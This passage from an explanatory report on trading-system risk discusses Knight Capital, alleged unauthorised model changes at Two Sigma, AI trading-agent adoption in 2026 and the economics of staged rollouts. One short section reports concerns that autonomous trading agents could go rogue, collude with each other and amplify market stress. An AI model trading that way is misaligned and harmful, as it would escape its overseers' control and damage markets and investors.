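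A backtest could not have caught the fault, because it checks trading decisions, and Knight's customers had made those. Paper trading on a separate server would also have missed it. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million and criticised it for responding too narrowly to earlier incidents. In October 2011, for instance, a trading desk had used leftover test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether other systems could send wrong orders.

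### Two Sigma: changes after approval

In the second case, the software ran without breaking down, but the models were no longer the ones the firm believed it was using. In January 2025, two investment advisers at Two Sigma settled charges that they had failed to address known weaknesses in their investment models. The firm agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also covered a separate breach of whistleblower rules, and had already repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts (SEC, 2025).

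The case concerned unauthorised changes to the parameters of models in live use. In September 2025, the SEC sued Jian Wu, the former employee it holds responsible, and prosecutors brought criminal charges. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. The SEC alleges that he presented the models' forecasts as original, although his changes had made the models copy other Two Sigma models, and that he earned millions of dollars in extra pay as a result. The SEC would have to prove these allegations in court.

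Copied forecasts do harm even when the originals are good. If a firm splits its money equally between two uncorrelated strategies, each with 10% volatility, the combined volatility is about 7%. If the second strategy secretly copies the first, the combined volatility is 10%, and the clients bear over 40% more risk than the firm intended.

A backtest before launch could not have caught this, because the alleged changes came later. A backtest of the altered models might even have looked fine, since they copied forecasts that the firm already trusted. Monitoring after launch could have caught it. The firm could have compared the live parameters with the approved ones every day and measured whether forecasts from supposedly different models were becoming more alike.

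Reconciliation would have helped only if the rerun used an archived copy of the approved model. If the backtest and the live system both read their parameters from the same altered file, their results would match. FINRA suggests that firms archive versions of their code. For machine-learning strategies, the archive also has to include the parameters. The person who maintains a model should not be able to edit the archived copy.

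### AI agents in late 2026

Most investment firms had not yet let AI agents trade on their own. In the consulting firm Mercer's survey of 131 asset managers in February and March 2026, 55% had AI in at least one investment process, but most described it as a tool for efficiency or assistance. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* reports that few allowed it real autonomy. In late November, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production.

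Traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while, because agents might go rogue and because relationships between people matter in trading. WatersTechnology's *Adoption with caution* reports that participants in an industry meeting agreed that fully autonomous behaviour was "nowhere near production-ready". A middle position is to automate execution under supervision, which Alex Voitenok of the asset manager Acadian discusses in *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026).

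People in cryptocurrency markets expect faster change. Alex Svanevik, who runs the analytics company Nansen, told Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*, that by 2028 "the norm will be to trade with agents". Svanevik's company serves that market, and the traders who doubt such a shift were talking about their own replacements, so both sides have a stake in their forecasts. Both forecasts may still be right, since an individual can hand a crypto account to an agent without the approvals a pension fund's manager needs.

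A firm's own staged testing cannot reveal some of the risks that worry regulators, because a pilot runs only that firm's agent at small size. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

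### What staging costs

Staging delays profit, which costs more when the opportunity fades quickly. Suppose a strategy would earn $1 million a month at full size, and that this amount halves every year as competitors find the same pattern. If it started at full size immediately, it would earn about $17.3 million in total. If it first went through a month of paper trading, two months at 10% of full size and three at 30%, it would earn $13.1 million, or 24% less. Staging would cost about 5% of the profit if the monthly amount halved every five years, and 65% if it halved every three months.

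Staging also reduces losses on strategies that don't work. If a bad strategy loses $1 million a month at full size, it loses $6 million in six months without staging and $1.1 million with it. Staging saves $4.9 million on each bad strategy but costs $4.2 million on each good one that fades over a year. It pays for itself if more than about 46% of the strategies that reach this point are bad, and counting accidents like Knight's would lower that threshold.

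Evidence on how fast real opportunities fade is mixed. The bank strategies Liu studied returned 3.6% a year in the six months before launch and 1.5% in the six months after. Such a large, early drop looks more like the result of flattering backtests than of competitors gradually removing an opportunity, so a few more months of testing would have given up little profit. But some strategies that react to news or to a temporary feature of one exchange may stop working before a careful firm finishes its pilot.

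A firm in a hurry can shorten the stages that depend on time, for example by running paper trading and a very small pilot together. Skipping the other stages would save much less time. A stress rerun may take an afternoon, and a second technician could have compared Knight's eight servers in minutes.
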